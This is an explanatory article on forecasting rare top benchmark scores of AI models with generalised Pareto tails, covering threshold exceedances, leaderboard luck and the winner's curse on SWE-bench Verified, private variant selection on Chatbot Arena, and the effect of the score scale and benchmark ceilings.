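# Forecasting rare top benchmark scores across AI models with generalised Pareto tails

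## Threshold exceedances and the generalised Pareto distribution

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score AI models, usually by the percentage a model gets right. Suppose testers have scored 400 models on one benchmark, none has reached 95%, and someone wants to know the chance that at least one of the next hundred will. Counting past successes doesn't help, because there are none. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations, provides another way to estimate it. The forecaster picks a high score as a threshold, keeps only the models above it, fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it, and extends the curve beyond the best score so far. This is the peaks-over-threshold method, which hydrologists introduced for extreme water levels.

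### Why a curve through all the scores is a poor guide

A normal distribution fitted to all 400 scores is the obvious alternative, but it fits the upper tail poorly. Suppose the scores, which are invented for this example, have a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 15 points. A score of 95% is then 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution has 0.38% of its probability beyond that point. This gives a 32% chance that at least one of a hundred new models will score above 95%, but also a 13% chance that at least one will score above 100%, which is impossible. The fitted distribution also implies that 19 of the 400 models score above 80%, while the sample has 40.

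Of the 400 scores, 360 lie below 80%, and these largely determine the mean and standard deviation. As a result, adding weak models can make a record score look more likely. For example, adding fifty small models that each score 20% lowers the mean to 51.1%, raises the standard deviation to 17.9 points, and raises the forecast probability of a 95% score from 32% to 51%.

Human height has the same problem. It follows a normal curve only up to two or three standard deviations from the mean, so anyone who assumes the curve continues will underestimate how extreme the tallest and shortest people are (AidanGoth, 2023, *Forecasting extreme outcomes*). *Multivariate peaks over thresholds models* (Rootzén, Segers and Wadsworth, 2016) gives the general reasoning behind the threshold method, which is that extreme events often differ from everyday ones, and when they do, only other extreme events are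 informative about them.

### Exceedances and excesses

Fix a threshold $u$, here 80%. A score above $u$ is an exceedance, and the amount by which it is above is its excess, so a model at 87% is an exceedance with an excess of 7 points. The exceedance rate is the share of all models that are above $u$, here 40 out of 400, or 0.10. For any score $x$ above the threshold, the chance that a model $X$ beats it splits in two:

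$$P(X > x) = P(X > u)\cdot P(X - u > x - u \mid X > u).$$

The forecaster can estimate the first factor by counting. The second factor is the chance that an exceedance has an excess larger than $x-u$. Estimating it requires a curve, because no model has yet had an excess of 15 points. The two factors can also change separately. Smith and Weissman note in their draft textbook *Extreme Values* that a warming climate might bring more days above a threshold without changing how far those days go above it, or the reverse.

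### The formula and its three kinds of tail

The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. It gives the probability that an excess is at most $y$ as

$$G(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where the scale $\sigma > 0$ sets the typical size of an excess and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. At $\xi = 0$ the formula has no direct meaning, and its limit $1 - e^{-y/\sigma}$ takes its place. Some authors write $\gamma$ for $\xi$, and some older papers use $k$ for $-\xi$, so the sign is worth checking before one compares two published fits.

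If the shape is negative, the bracket shrinks as $y$ grows and reaches zero at $y = -\sigma/\xi$, so the tail ends at $u - \sigma/\xi$. The beta distribution, a standard model for proportions between 0 and 1, has a tail of this kind. Near the top, the chance that a beta variable exceeds $t$ is proportional to $(1-t)^b$, where $b$ is one of its two parameters, and the shape is $-1/b$. With $b = 4$ the shape is $-0.25$, and each halving of the distance to the endpoint divides the chance by 16. When both parameters are 1, the beta distribution is uniform and the shape is $-1$.

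The exponential distribution has shape zero. There is no endpoint, and every further $\sigma$ divides the chance by the same factor, about 2.7.

With a positive shape, the tail follows a power law and falls off much more slowly than an exponential. Student's $t$ distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has shape $1/\nu$. With four degrees of freedom, doubling a value far out in the tail reduces the chance of exceeding it by a factor of about 16. Large insurance claims tend to have tails of this kind. Smith and Weissman describe 393 claims by a multinational oil company, of which the largest made up 26% of the total and the ten largest 55%.

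For the invented benchmark, take a scale of 5 points over the threshold of 80% and vary only the shape:

| Shape | Endpoint | Chance that an exceedance passes 95% | Chance that any one model does | Chance that at least one of the next 100 does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.25 | 100% | 0.39% | 0.039% | 4% |
| 0 | none | 5.0% | 0.50% | 39% |
| +0.25 | none | 10.7% | 1.07% | 66% |

In the top row, the excess needed is 15 points, and the probability that an exceedance is at least that large is $(1 - 0.25 \times 15/5)^4 = 0.25^4 = 0.0039$. Multiplying by the exceedance rate of 0.10 gives 0.00039 for any one model, so the probability for a hundred models is $1 - (1 - 0.00039)^{100}$, or about 0.038. The fifty weak models that distorted the bell curve fit have little effect here. They don't change the 40 excesses, but they lower the exceedance rate to 40 out of 450, which reduces the forecast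 from 3.8% to 3.4%. The forecast should fall if the next hundred models include weak ones in the same proportion.

Changing the shape alone moves the answer from 4% to 66%, so much of the work in this method goes into estimating it. The existing scores provide some evidence. With a scale of 5, the chance that all 40 exceedances would have stayed below 95% is about 1% for a shape of +0.25, 13% for zero and 86% for −0.25. Even without data, a positive shape can be ruled out in the limit, because it requires a distribution with no upper bound and a percentage cannot exceed 100. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which fits these tails to the scores a search system gives to documents, imposes $\xi \leq 0$ for this reason.

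A fitted endpoint is less reliable than its formula suggests. Smith and Weissman fitted a closely related model to yearly maximum temperatures in Kelowna, British Columbia, allowing for global warming, and estimated that the highest possible temperature there in 2021 was 41.6 °C. Kelowna recorded 44.6 °C on 30 June that year. The estimate can also be uninformative. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that an attempt to estimate the endpoint of a score distribution directly was dropped because, on every benchmark, the fitted endpoint equalled the best score in the sample.

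### The theorem behind the formula

So far the generalised Pareto curve is just one flexible curve among many. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem is the reason for preferring it. Write $F(x)$ for the probability that a score is at most $x$, and $x^*$ for the upper end of the distribution, which may be infinite. The excesses over $u$ then have the distribution

$$F_u(y) = \frac{F(u+y) - F(u)}{1 - F(u)}.$$

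If $F$ lies in what the theory calls a domain of attraction, there is a scale $\sigma(u) > 0$ for each threshold such that

$$\lim_{u \to x^*} F_u\big(\sigma(u)\,y\big) = 1 - (1 + \xi y)^{-1/\xi}$$

for some fixed $\xi$. In words: raise the threshold towards the top of the distribution, measure the excesses in units that suit that threshold, and their distribution approaches a generalised Pareto, whatever $F$ looks like lower down. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare this with the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities approach a normal distribution almost regardless of what the quantities are.

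August Balkema and Laurens de Haan published their version of the result in 1974. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, derived it without tying it to a particular application and offered it as a way to estimate the probabilities of extreme future observations. Anthony Davison and Richard Smith developed its statistical treatment in a 1990 paper, and Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, call it the most popular approach to the tail of a single variable.

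$F$ is in a domain of attraction if the largest of $n$ independent draws from $F$ can be shifted and rescaled so that its distribution converges, as $n$ grows, to a limit that is not a single point. Pickands proved that the excesses converge exactly when these maxima do, and with the same $\xi$.

This is a mild requirement, and Pickands notes that all common continuous distributions meet it. Smith and Weissman give as an exception a distribution whose chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/\log x$ for large $x$. Its tail is so heavy that multiplying $x$ by a thousand barely changes the chance, and no rescaling produces a limit. Discrete distributions such as the Poisson typically fail too, because they are too lumpy. Benchmark scores are also, strictly, discrete. With 200 questions, a score moves in steps of half a point, which is probably harmless when a typical excess is 5 points. The steps become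 a problem with 30 questions, where each is 3.3 points and several top models tie.

The limit concerns a single distribution $F$. Applying it to a sample also requires assuming that the observed scores are independent draws from $F$ and that future scores will be drawn from the same $F$.

The theorem also doesn't specify how high the threshold has to be, and for some distributions it has to be impractically high. The normal distribution has limiting shape zero, but it approaches the limit so slowly that a negative shape fits better at any realistic sample size. Under Smith and Weissman's approximation, the best shape for the maximum of a thousand normal draws is about −0.10, and for a million draws it is still about −0.04. A negative shape implies a finite upper endpoint, which the normal distribution doesn't have, so an endpoint in a fit is weak evidence that a real one exists. A fit can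 also show no endpoint when there is one, because some distributions with a true upper limit have limiting shape zero.

### Why so few limits are possible

Distributions with nothing else in common can share one family of tails. *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* (de Haan, 1971) explains why with a light bulb. After the bulb has burned for $t$ hours, its residual life is the excess of its lifetime over the threshold $t$. If lifetimes are exponential, a bulb that has burned for a year has the same distribution of residual life as a new one. If lifetimes are not exponential, this distribution changes with $t$. Suppose that, after rescaling, it converges as $t$ grows, and let $S(x)$ be the limiting probability that the rescaled residual life exceeds $x$.

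Now wait a little longer, until the bulb has survived a further $y$ on the rescaled axis. This is just another late moment in the bulb's life, so the life that remains must again follow $S$, apart from a new scale $A(y)$. Surviving $y$ and then a further $x$ of the new units therefore has probability

$$S\big(y + x\,A(y)\big) = S(x)\,S(y).$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Since $S$ is strictly decreasing, the left-hand arguments must agree, so $y + xA(y) = x + yA(x)$. That forces $A(y) = 1 + cy$ for some constant $c$: as the threshold rises, the scale can change only along a straight line. The equation becomes

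$$S(x + y + cxy) = S(x)\,S(y).$$

For $c = 0$ the equation is $S(x+y) = S(x)S(y)$, and the exponential is its only solution. Otherwise, put $p = 1 + cx$ and $q = 1 + cy$. Then $1 + c(x + y + cxy) = pq$, so $S$, as a function of these new variables, maps products to products and must be a power. Hence $S(x) = (1 + cx)^{-\alpha}$, a generalised Pareto tail with $\xi = 1/\alpha$. De Haan considered only lifetimes without an upper limit, which excludes negative $c$; the same algebra with negative $c$ gives the tails that have an endpoint. The form of the tail does not depend on the details of the original distribution, because cutting off the lower part of such a limit must, after rescaling, give the same limit again.

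### The older method of block maxima

Extreme value theory began with maxima, and many analysts still model them. They divide the data into blocks, usually years, keep the largest value in each, and fit the generalised extreme value distribution, which is the counterpart for maxima of the generalised Pareto. In a classic case that Smith and Weissman recompute, 92 years of annual maximum floods at Hartford, Connecticut, give a shape parameter of −0.26 and a highest possible flood of 33.2 feet, compared with a recorded maximum of 30 feet.

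A list of AI models has no natural block like the year in river data, so any division into blocks would be arbitrary. It would also waste data. Twenty blocks of 20 models yield only 20 maxima, including some unremarkable scores from weak blocks, and leave out the second-best score in a strong block. The 80% threshold keeps the 40 highest scores.

The two methods agree about the tail, and the link between them is handy for forecasting. If the number of exceedances among the next batch of models follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events) with mean $\lambda$, then the chance that the best of the batch stays at or below $x$ is

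$$\exp\left\{-\lambda\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

With an exceedance rate of 0.10, we expect $\lambda = 10$ exceedances among 100 new models. If the shape is −0.25 and the scale is 5, the chance that none passes 95% is $\exp(-10 \times 0.0039) = 0.96$, so the chance that at least one does is 4%, as before.

### Threshold stability

The straight line in de Haan's argument has a practical form. Suppose the excesses over a threshold $u_0$ follow a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, with scale $\sigma_0$ and shape $\xi$, and someone raises the threshold to $u$. Let $d = u - u_0$. Among the models that pass the new threshold, the chance of an excess larger than $y$ over it is the chance of passing $u_0 + d + y$ divided by the chance of passing $u_0 + d$:

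$$\frac{\left(1 + \xi(d+y)/\sigma_0\right)^{-1/\xi}}{\left(1 + \xi d/\sigma_0\right)^{-1/\xi}} = \left(\frac{\sigma_0 + \xi d + \xi y}{\sigma_0 + \xi d}\right)^{-1/\xi} = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma_0 + \xi d}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The last expression is again a generalised Pareto tail, with the same shape $\xi$ but with scale $\sigma_0 + \xi(u - u_0)$. When $\xi = 0$, the scale remains $\sigma_0$ and the tail is exponential, which is the memoryless case.

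With $u_0 = 80\%$, a scale of 5 and a shape of −0.25, the invented benchmark gives:

| Threshold | Expected models above it | Scale | Endpoint | Chance that a given one of them passes 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 40 | 5 | 100% | 0.39% |
| 84% | 16.4 | 4 | 100% | 0.95% |
| 88% | 5.2 | 3 | 100% | 3.0% |
| 92% | 1.0 | 2 | 100% | 15.3% |

The scale falls by a quarter of a point for every point the threshold rises, which keeps the endpoint at 100%. In each row, the second column times the last is 0.16, the expected number of models above 95% among the 400. The choice of threshold doesn't change this result, provided the tail is generalised Pareto from the lowest threshold upwards. If the shape were +0.25, the scale would grow from 5 to 8 over the same range, and the average amount by which models exceed the threshold would increase as the threshold rose.

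As Padoan and Rizzelli explain, this property lets an analyst carry a fit from a threshold with plenty of data above it to a much higher one with little or none. This extrapolation is also the method's main risk. In the last row about one model is left, so the 15.3% comes almost entirely from the pattern between 80% and 92% and the assumption that it continues. Engelke and colleagues argue more generally that any guarantee about a region without data has to come from assumptions.

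### Conditions that benchmark scores may break

The theory requires independent draws from one fixed distribution. Models that share a base model, training data or a developer tend to succeed and fail together, however, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a statistical study of leaderboards, allows for any dependence between different models' results on the same task. The distribution may not be fixed either, because newer models usually score higher than older ones. The analyst also has to decide which models count as draws from it, a question that rarely arises with floods on a single river. The tail must keep the same form up to the score in question, but scores can pile up against a ceiling near 100%, or lower if some test items are faulty. Estimating the tail's shape also requires enough exceedances. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) compared one language model's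 toxicity scores with and without added noise, and the two fitted shapes differed by 0.28 on 100 exceedances each and by 0.009 on about 1,500.

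## Choosing the population of models and allowing for luck in its top scores

The forecasts for the invented benchmark concerned "the next hundred models", without saying which models count or how testers would run them. Nobody could check such a forecast. A target that someone can check is the probability

$$P\big(\max(X_1,\dots,X_m) > x\big),$$

where $X_1,\dots,X_m$ are the scores of the next $m$ models of a stated kind, on a stated version of the benchmark and under one protocol, meaning the same prompts, tools, token limits and scoring rules. If each model independently passes $x$ with probability $p$, this equals $1-(1-p)^m$, the formula behind the earlier tables.

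If these details are left open, even a question about the past can lack an answer. One example is whether any system had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of February 2026. The benchmark consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and a system solves a task if its code change passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports a best score of 80.9%, but the best score on the benchmark's official leaderboard four days later was 79.2%.

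### Which models count

The largest available population is all public fine-tunes, which are models made by training an existing model further. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered scores for about 5,000 trained models and tested some 2,000 more. Many share a base model, so they provide less information than the same number of independent models would. Zhang and colleagues also found outliers in every model family, so they estimated the 98th percentile at each level of training compute rather than the maximum. A tail forecast can't avoid outliers this way, because it is fitted to the exceedances, which include any outlying high scores that are really errors.

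Keeping one entry per developer removes much of the overlap but discards most of the models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers, and counted 243 models from 42 developers. If the single entry is the developer's best model, its score is also a different kind of quantity, a maximum over many models for some developers and over one or two for others. Developers with more models on the Arena tended to have higher top scores.

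Coding benchmarks add a further choice because each model runs inside an agent, the software that lets it read files and run commands. The SWE-bench project keeps one list of systems that combine any agent with any model, and another on which every model runs in the same minimal agent. A good model can appear several times on the first list, as in February 2026, when three of the top seven entries ran on Claude 4.5 Opus. The second list compares models more directly but doesn't show how much a better agent would improve their scores.

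A forecaster who includes only frontier releases has to define "frontier" by something known before the test, such as which model a developer sells as its flagship. If "frontier" means "scored well", the forecaster has selected on the outcome and the exceedance rate means nothing. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard run by an independent tester, lists about 16 flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

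| Population | Example | Entries | Top tenth | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All public fine-tunes | Models collected by Zhang and colleagues | about 7,000 | 700 | Closed models, including most of the strongest |
| Agent-and-model pairs | Official SWE-bench Verified list, February 2026 | 173 | 17 | Systems that nobody submitted |
| Models in one fixed agent | Vals AI, September 2026 | 84 | 8 | Gains from better agents |
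| One entry per developer | Chatbot Arena, up to April 2025 | 42 | 4 | Each developer's other models |
| Frontier releases only | Three developers' flagships at Vals AI | about 16 | 1 or 2 | A surprise from anyone else |

The population should be the one that the future models will come from, and $m$ has to count the same things. A hundred more agent-and-model pairs could arrive fairly soon, but a hundred more flagships from three developers would take several years. People most often care about flagships, but 16 scores are too few to support a tail fit. A workable compromise is to estimate the shape and scale from a wider population, such as the 84 models in one agent, and only the exceedance rate from the flagships. This assumes that flagships above the threshold exceed it by similar amounts to other models, which is hard to verify with so few flagships.

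### One protocol, and all of its scores

Changing the protocol can affect a score more than changing the model. At Vals AI, GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal agent, 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex agent and 76.2% in the Factory agent. If a forecaster pools such entries, the spread of scores partly reflects differences between agents. Even with a single agent, models use different amounts of computing, because Vals AI runs each one at its provider's default settings with the highest token limit it accepts. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 5.9 million tokens per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol used about half a million. A forecaster has to decide whether the question limits how much computing a model can use.

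Protocols also change while the benchmark's name stays the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a February 2026 upgrade to the group's agent, test environment and token limits that raised scores significantly, so its results from before and after don't belong in one sample. The task set varies too. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, OpenAI reported GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. This probably matters little, because the 16 tasks that Epoch AI drops could move a score by at most 3.2 points, and at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them. The protocol is harder to identify for scores that developers announce themselves. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that these scores come with very little information about the agent, prompts, tools or sampling.

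Developers also choose which scores to announce. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, saying that many of the tests were faulty and that models had seen the tasks in training. A sample built from announcements would lose a leading developer from that date, although Vals AI kept testing OpenAI's models.

If developers hold back mainly poor scores, they inflate the exceedance rate. Suppose that 100 of the 360 invented models below 80% had never published a score. The 40 excesses would stay the same, but the exceedance rate would rise from 0.10 to 40 out of 300, or 0.133, and the forecast for a score above 95% would rise from 3.8% to 5.1%. The higher forecast is right for the next hundred published scores but too high for the next hundred models that developers train.

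### Luck in a single score

A benchmark score uses a limited number of tasks to estimate a model's true score, $\tau$, which is the share of all tasks of that kind the model would solve. On $N$ tasks drawn at random, the observed score varies around $\tau$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)/N}$. For a true score of 79%, the standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points on 500 tasks and 5.8 on 50.

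This error adds to the real differences between models, so observed scores are more spread out than true ones. If a hundred models all had a true score of 79% and their errors were independent, the whole tail would be luck, and the best model would score about 83.6% on 500 tasks. Real errors are partly shared, because an unusually easy set of tasks helps every model, so they spread scores out less than independent errors would.

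For the invented benchmark the effect has an exact form. Suppose the tail with scale 5 and shape −0.25 describes true scores, and continues a little way below 80%. The chance that a model's true failure rate is below $q$ is then $0.10\,(q/0.2)^4$. A model with failure rate $q$ gets at most $k$ of $N$ tasks wrong with the usual binomial probability, and averaging this over all models gives

$$0.10 \times \frac{(k+1)(k+2)(k+3)(k+4)}{0.2^4\,(N+1)(N+2)(N+3)(N+4)}.$$

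To pass 95%, a model may miss at most 24 tasks out of 500, 9 out of 200 or 2 out of 50.

| What has to pass 95% | Chance for any one model | Chance for at least one of the next 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True score | 0.039% | 3.8% |
| Score on 500 tasks | 0.048% | 4.7% |
| Score on 200 tasks | 0.064% | 6.2% |
| Score on 50 tasks | 0.30% | 26% |

On a benchmark with 500 tasks, correcting for luck changes the forecast modestly, by less than the uncertainty about the tail's shape does. If the benchmark had only 50 tasks, most scores above 95% would belong to models whose true score is lower.

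### The winner's curse on SWE-bench Verified

Sorting a leaderboard by score puts lucky models near the top, so the leader's score overstates its true score on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize's value. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks using the m-out-of-N bootstrap, where m is a number of tasks, not models. For SWE-bench Verified, the method works as follows.

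1. Write the results as a table with 500 rows for the tasks and 173 columns for the entries.
2. Draw 268 rows at random with replacement, 268 being $500^{0.9}$ rounded down. Each row stays whole, so models that fail on the same tasks continue to do so.
3. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn rows. Take the entry that comes first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw. The difference is the luck that put it first.
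4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{268/500} = 0.73$, because luck is larger on 268 tasks than on 500, and subtract the result from the leader's score.

The same steps for second place, third place and so on give an adjustment for each position.

Drawing fewer than 500 rows is important because the observed gaps between closely matched models are partly luck, and a draw of 500 rows would largely preserve them as if they were real. A smaller draw adds enough noise to reorder these models, while models with a clear lead mostly keep it.

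In the leaderboard snapshot of 27 February 2026, two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and the method lowers both to 78.3%. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points, but the tied entries share the first two places, so the method lowers each by the average for those places, 0.90 points. The tied entries came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws and the third-placed entry in 26.4%, so the three are nearly tied. *SOTA or Luck?* also records the range of places each entry occupies in the middle 80% of draws, and groups neighbouring entries into a tier if their ranges share at least one place. Thirteen of the 173 entries are in the top tier. During 2025 the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, so anyone who treated every new record as a gain in ability would have mistaken noise for a gain about half the time.

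Across all 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranges from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. It exceeds one point on seven benchmarks. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

The proof behind the method assumes that the set of models is fixed and that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution. It also assumes that models fall into tiers, with exactly equal true scores within each tier and clear gaps between tiers, which *SOTA or Luck?* presents as an idealisation. Real tasks are not independent, since many come from the same code repository. Letting all tasks from a repository vary together hardly changed the adjustment for first place (1.16 points against 1.12), but it cut the leading tier from 13 entries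 to 4. The size of the adjustment therefore seems more reliable than the membership of the leading tier. The adjustment also depends on how many rows are drawn, and it grows to 1.91 points with $500^{0.4}$, or 12, rows.

Two tests support the correction. In the first, the researchers randomly split each benchmark's tasks into halves 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. In the second, they simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. The correction reduced the leader's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, while an ordinary bootstrap with full-size draws reduced it to 0.46.

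The correction is less reliable for a single leaderboard than these averages suggest. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks it left 3.2 of 7.8 points uncorrected in the split test, and on a 50-task airline benchmark it subtracted 1.6 points too many. It can also lower the score of a leader that is plainly ahead and needs no correction.

The February snapshot is out of date. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% at Vals AI, and 27 of the 88 entries there were above the old record of 79.2%, though under a different protocol. A rise of 18 points is ten times the sampling error, so it reflects newer and better models (and perhaps their exposure to the tasks) rather than luck. Luck still makes the order at the top uncertain, because the first three entries are within 0.8 points of one another and each score has a standard error of about that size. Vals AI has since archived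 the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it, so a forecast tied to its protocol could not be checked against future scores.

### Private variants

Resampling the tasks can't detect selection that happened before a score reached the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories tested none.

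To see how much a developer could gain by selecting its best score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap. They do, but a developer allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains on average, even when the difference is pure noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the average gain is about 6 points.

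How much a developer gains from testing many variants is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points from 50 variants after 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Arena's side, points out that the simulation mixes two effects. A developer who tests many variants may find one that is truly better or one that got lucky, and only the gain from luck fades with new votes. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in force since April 2026, developers may still test several variants, but a score from private testing is preliminary until enough votes have come in after the release. A lucky score on a fixed benchmark stays because there are no new votes to correct it, and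 if the tasks are public, nobody outside the company can count the attempts.

The effect on a fitted tail is easy to work out. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one variant scores at most $x$. If a developer tests $k$ independent variants and publishes the best, the published score exceeds $x$ with probability

$$1 - F(x)^k \approx k\,\big(1 - F(x)\big)$$

when $x$ is far out in the tail. The excesses over a high threshold therefore keep nearly the same distribution, with the same shape, while the exceedance rate grows by a factor of $k$. On the invented benchmark with shape −0.25, a single variant has a 0.039% chance of passing 95%. The best of ten has 0.39%, and the chance that at least one of a hundred releases passes rises from 4% to 32%. The threshold has to rise too, since 65% of such releases would be above 80%, which is no longer a tail. Variants of one model resemble one another,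 so ten of them amount to fewer than ten independent attempts.

A constant $k$ does not distort a forecast of published scores, because the past scores already include its effect. The forecast becomes unreliable if $k$ changes. For example, if developers start to test twice as many variants, each release becomes about twice as likely to produce a very high score, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier scores. If one developer tests 27 variants and another tests one, the top scores come disproportionately from the first, and the forecast also depends on which of them makes the next $m$ releases.

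### Published score or true ability

A forecaster can target either the next published score or the next true score. To forecast the published score, the forecaster fits the tail to the scores as published, including luck and selection, and assumes that the number of tasks and the developers' habits stay the same. Anyone can later check this forecast against the leaderboard. To forecast the true score, the forecaster replaces $X_j$ with $\tau_j$ in the target and must first remove the noise.

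To allow for luck in the top scores, it is better to fit two layers at once: a generalised Pareto tail for the models' true scores, and a binomial distribution for each model's number of correct answers given its true score. The calculation above for 500, 200 and 50 tasks has the same structure, but it starts from a known tail instead of estimating one. Subtracting the adjustments of *SOTA or Luck?* from the top scores and fitting a tail to the results overcorrects, because each adjusted score estimates the average true score of whichever model lands in that position, and these averages lie closer together than the true scores do. With normal distributions, for example, a true spread of 3.0 points and an error of 1.8 points produce an observed spread of 3.5, but the best estimates of the individual true scores have a spread of only 2.6.

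Neither layer accounts for training on the test, and neither accounts for private selection unless the developer says how many variants it tried. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. For such a model, the benchmark tasks are no longer a random sample of the tasks it might meet, and a bigger benchmark from the same source would shrink the error bars without removing the bias. Testing a forecast of true ability therefore requires fresh tasks, ideally ones written after the model's training ended.

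## Choosing the score scale and dealing with benchmark ceilings

All the tails so far have been tails of percentage scores, but a score can also be written as the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed. A model that solves 95% of its tasks has a ratio of 19. Converting percentages to ratios doesn't change the models, but it can turn a tail with an upper limit into one without.

### One set of models, three shapes

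Write scores as fractions, and suppose that near 100% the share of models scoring above $x$ is $c(1-x)^\alpha$, as it is for the beta distribution. Among models above a threshold $u$, the chance of an excess larger than $y$ is then

$$\left(\frac{1-u-y}{1-u}\right)^{\alpha} = \left(1-\frac{y}{1-u}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This is a generalised Pareto tail with shape $-1/\alpha$ and scale $(1-u)/\alpha$.

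Now replace each score by its odds, $r = x/(1-x)$, the number of successes per failure. Since $1-x = 1/(1+r)$, the share of models with odds above $r$ is $c(1+r)^{-\alpha}$. Above a threshold $v$ on this scale, the chance of an excess larger than $y$ is

$$\left(1+\frac{y}{1+v}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

which is again a generalised Pareto tail, but with shape $+1/\alpha$ and scale $(1+v)/\alpha$.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\ell = \log r$. The share of models above $\ell$ is $c(1+e^{\ell})^{-\alpha}$, which approaches $c\,e^{-\alpha\ell}$ as $\ell$ grows, an exponential tail with shape 0.

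Take $\alpha = 2$ and $c = 2.5$, so that 10% of models score above 80%:

| Scale | Value at 80% | Value at 95% | Limiting shape | Endpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Logit | 1.39 | 2.94 | 0 | none |
| Odds | 4 | 19 | +0.5 | none |

Changing the scale need not change the forecast. An exceedance passes 95% with probability $(1 - 0.5 \times 0.15/0.10)^2 = 6.25\%$ on the raw scale and $(1 + 0.5 \times 15/2.5)^{-2} = 6.25\%$ on the odds scale. On the logit scale, the tail is exponential only in the limit, so an exponential fit is slightly off. With the right mean excess, it gives 6.8% for passing 95%, and 0.39% for passing 99%, where the true figure is 0.25%.

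With real data the scales can disagree by more. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analysed wave heights in the North Sea. Engineers care about both the height of a wave and the drag force it puts on a platform, which is proportional to the height squared. The fitted shape was −0.12 for the height and +0.11 for its square, and neither 95% interval included zero. The estimated height that waves exceed once a century was 14.66 metres from the first fit and 16.27 metres from the second. Squaring cannot change the sign of the limiting shape, so at least one fit gave the wrong sign.

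Wadsworth and colleagues propose replacing each value $r$ with $(r^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$ and estimating $\lambda$, which sets the score scale, along with the tail. For a power-law tail like that of the odds, they show that the limiting shape of the transformed values is $\lambda/\alpha$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the odds scale, $\lambda \to 0$ gives the logit, and $\lambda = -1$ gives $2 - 1/x$, which is almost the raw score near 100%. An analyst who is free to choose $\lambda$ can therefore get any shape. Estimating $\lambda$ from the data removes that freedom, but 40 exceedances are hardly enough to fit another parameter.

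Whether model scores have a "heavy" or a "bounded" tail is informative about capability only if the choice of scale is justified by what the scores are for. Someone who leaves an agent running until it makes a mistake cares about successes per failure, and on that scale the tail with $\alpha = 2$ has infinite variance. The raw percentage matters to someone who pays a fixed price for each failure, and on that scale the same models are close to the 100% maximum.

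### Faulty items lower the endpoint

A raw percentage has an endpoint at or below 100%, but an unconstrained fit can put it higher. With a threshold of 80% and a scale of 5 points, a shape of −0.2 implies a highest possible score of 105%, which is impossible. A shape of −1/3 implies 95%, which could be correct. Even if it is, models may still be able to get better at the task, because faulty items also limit scores.

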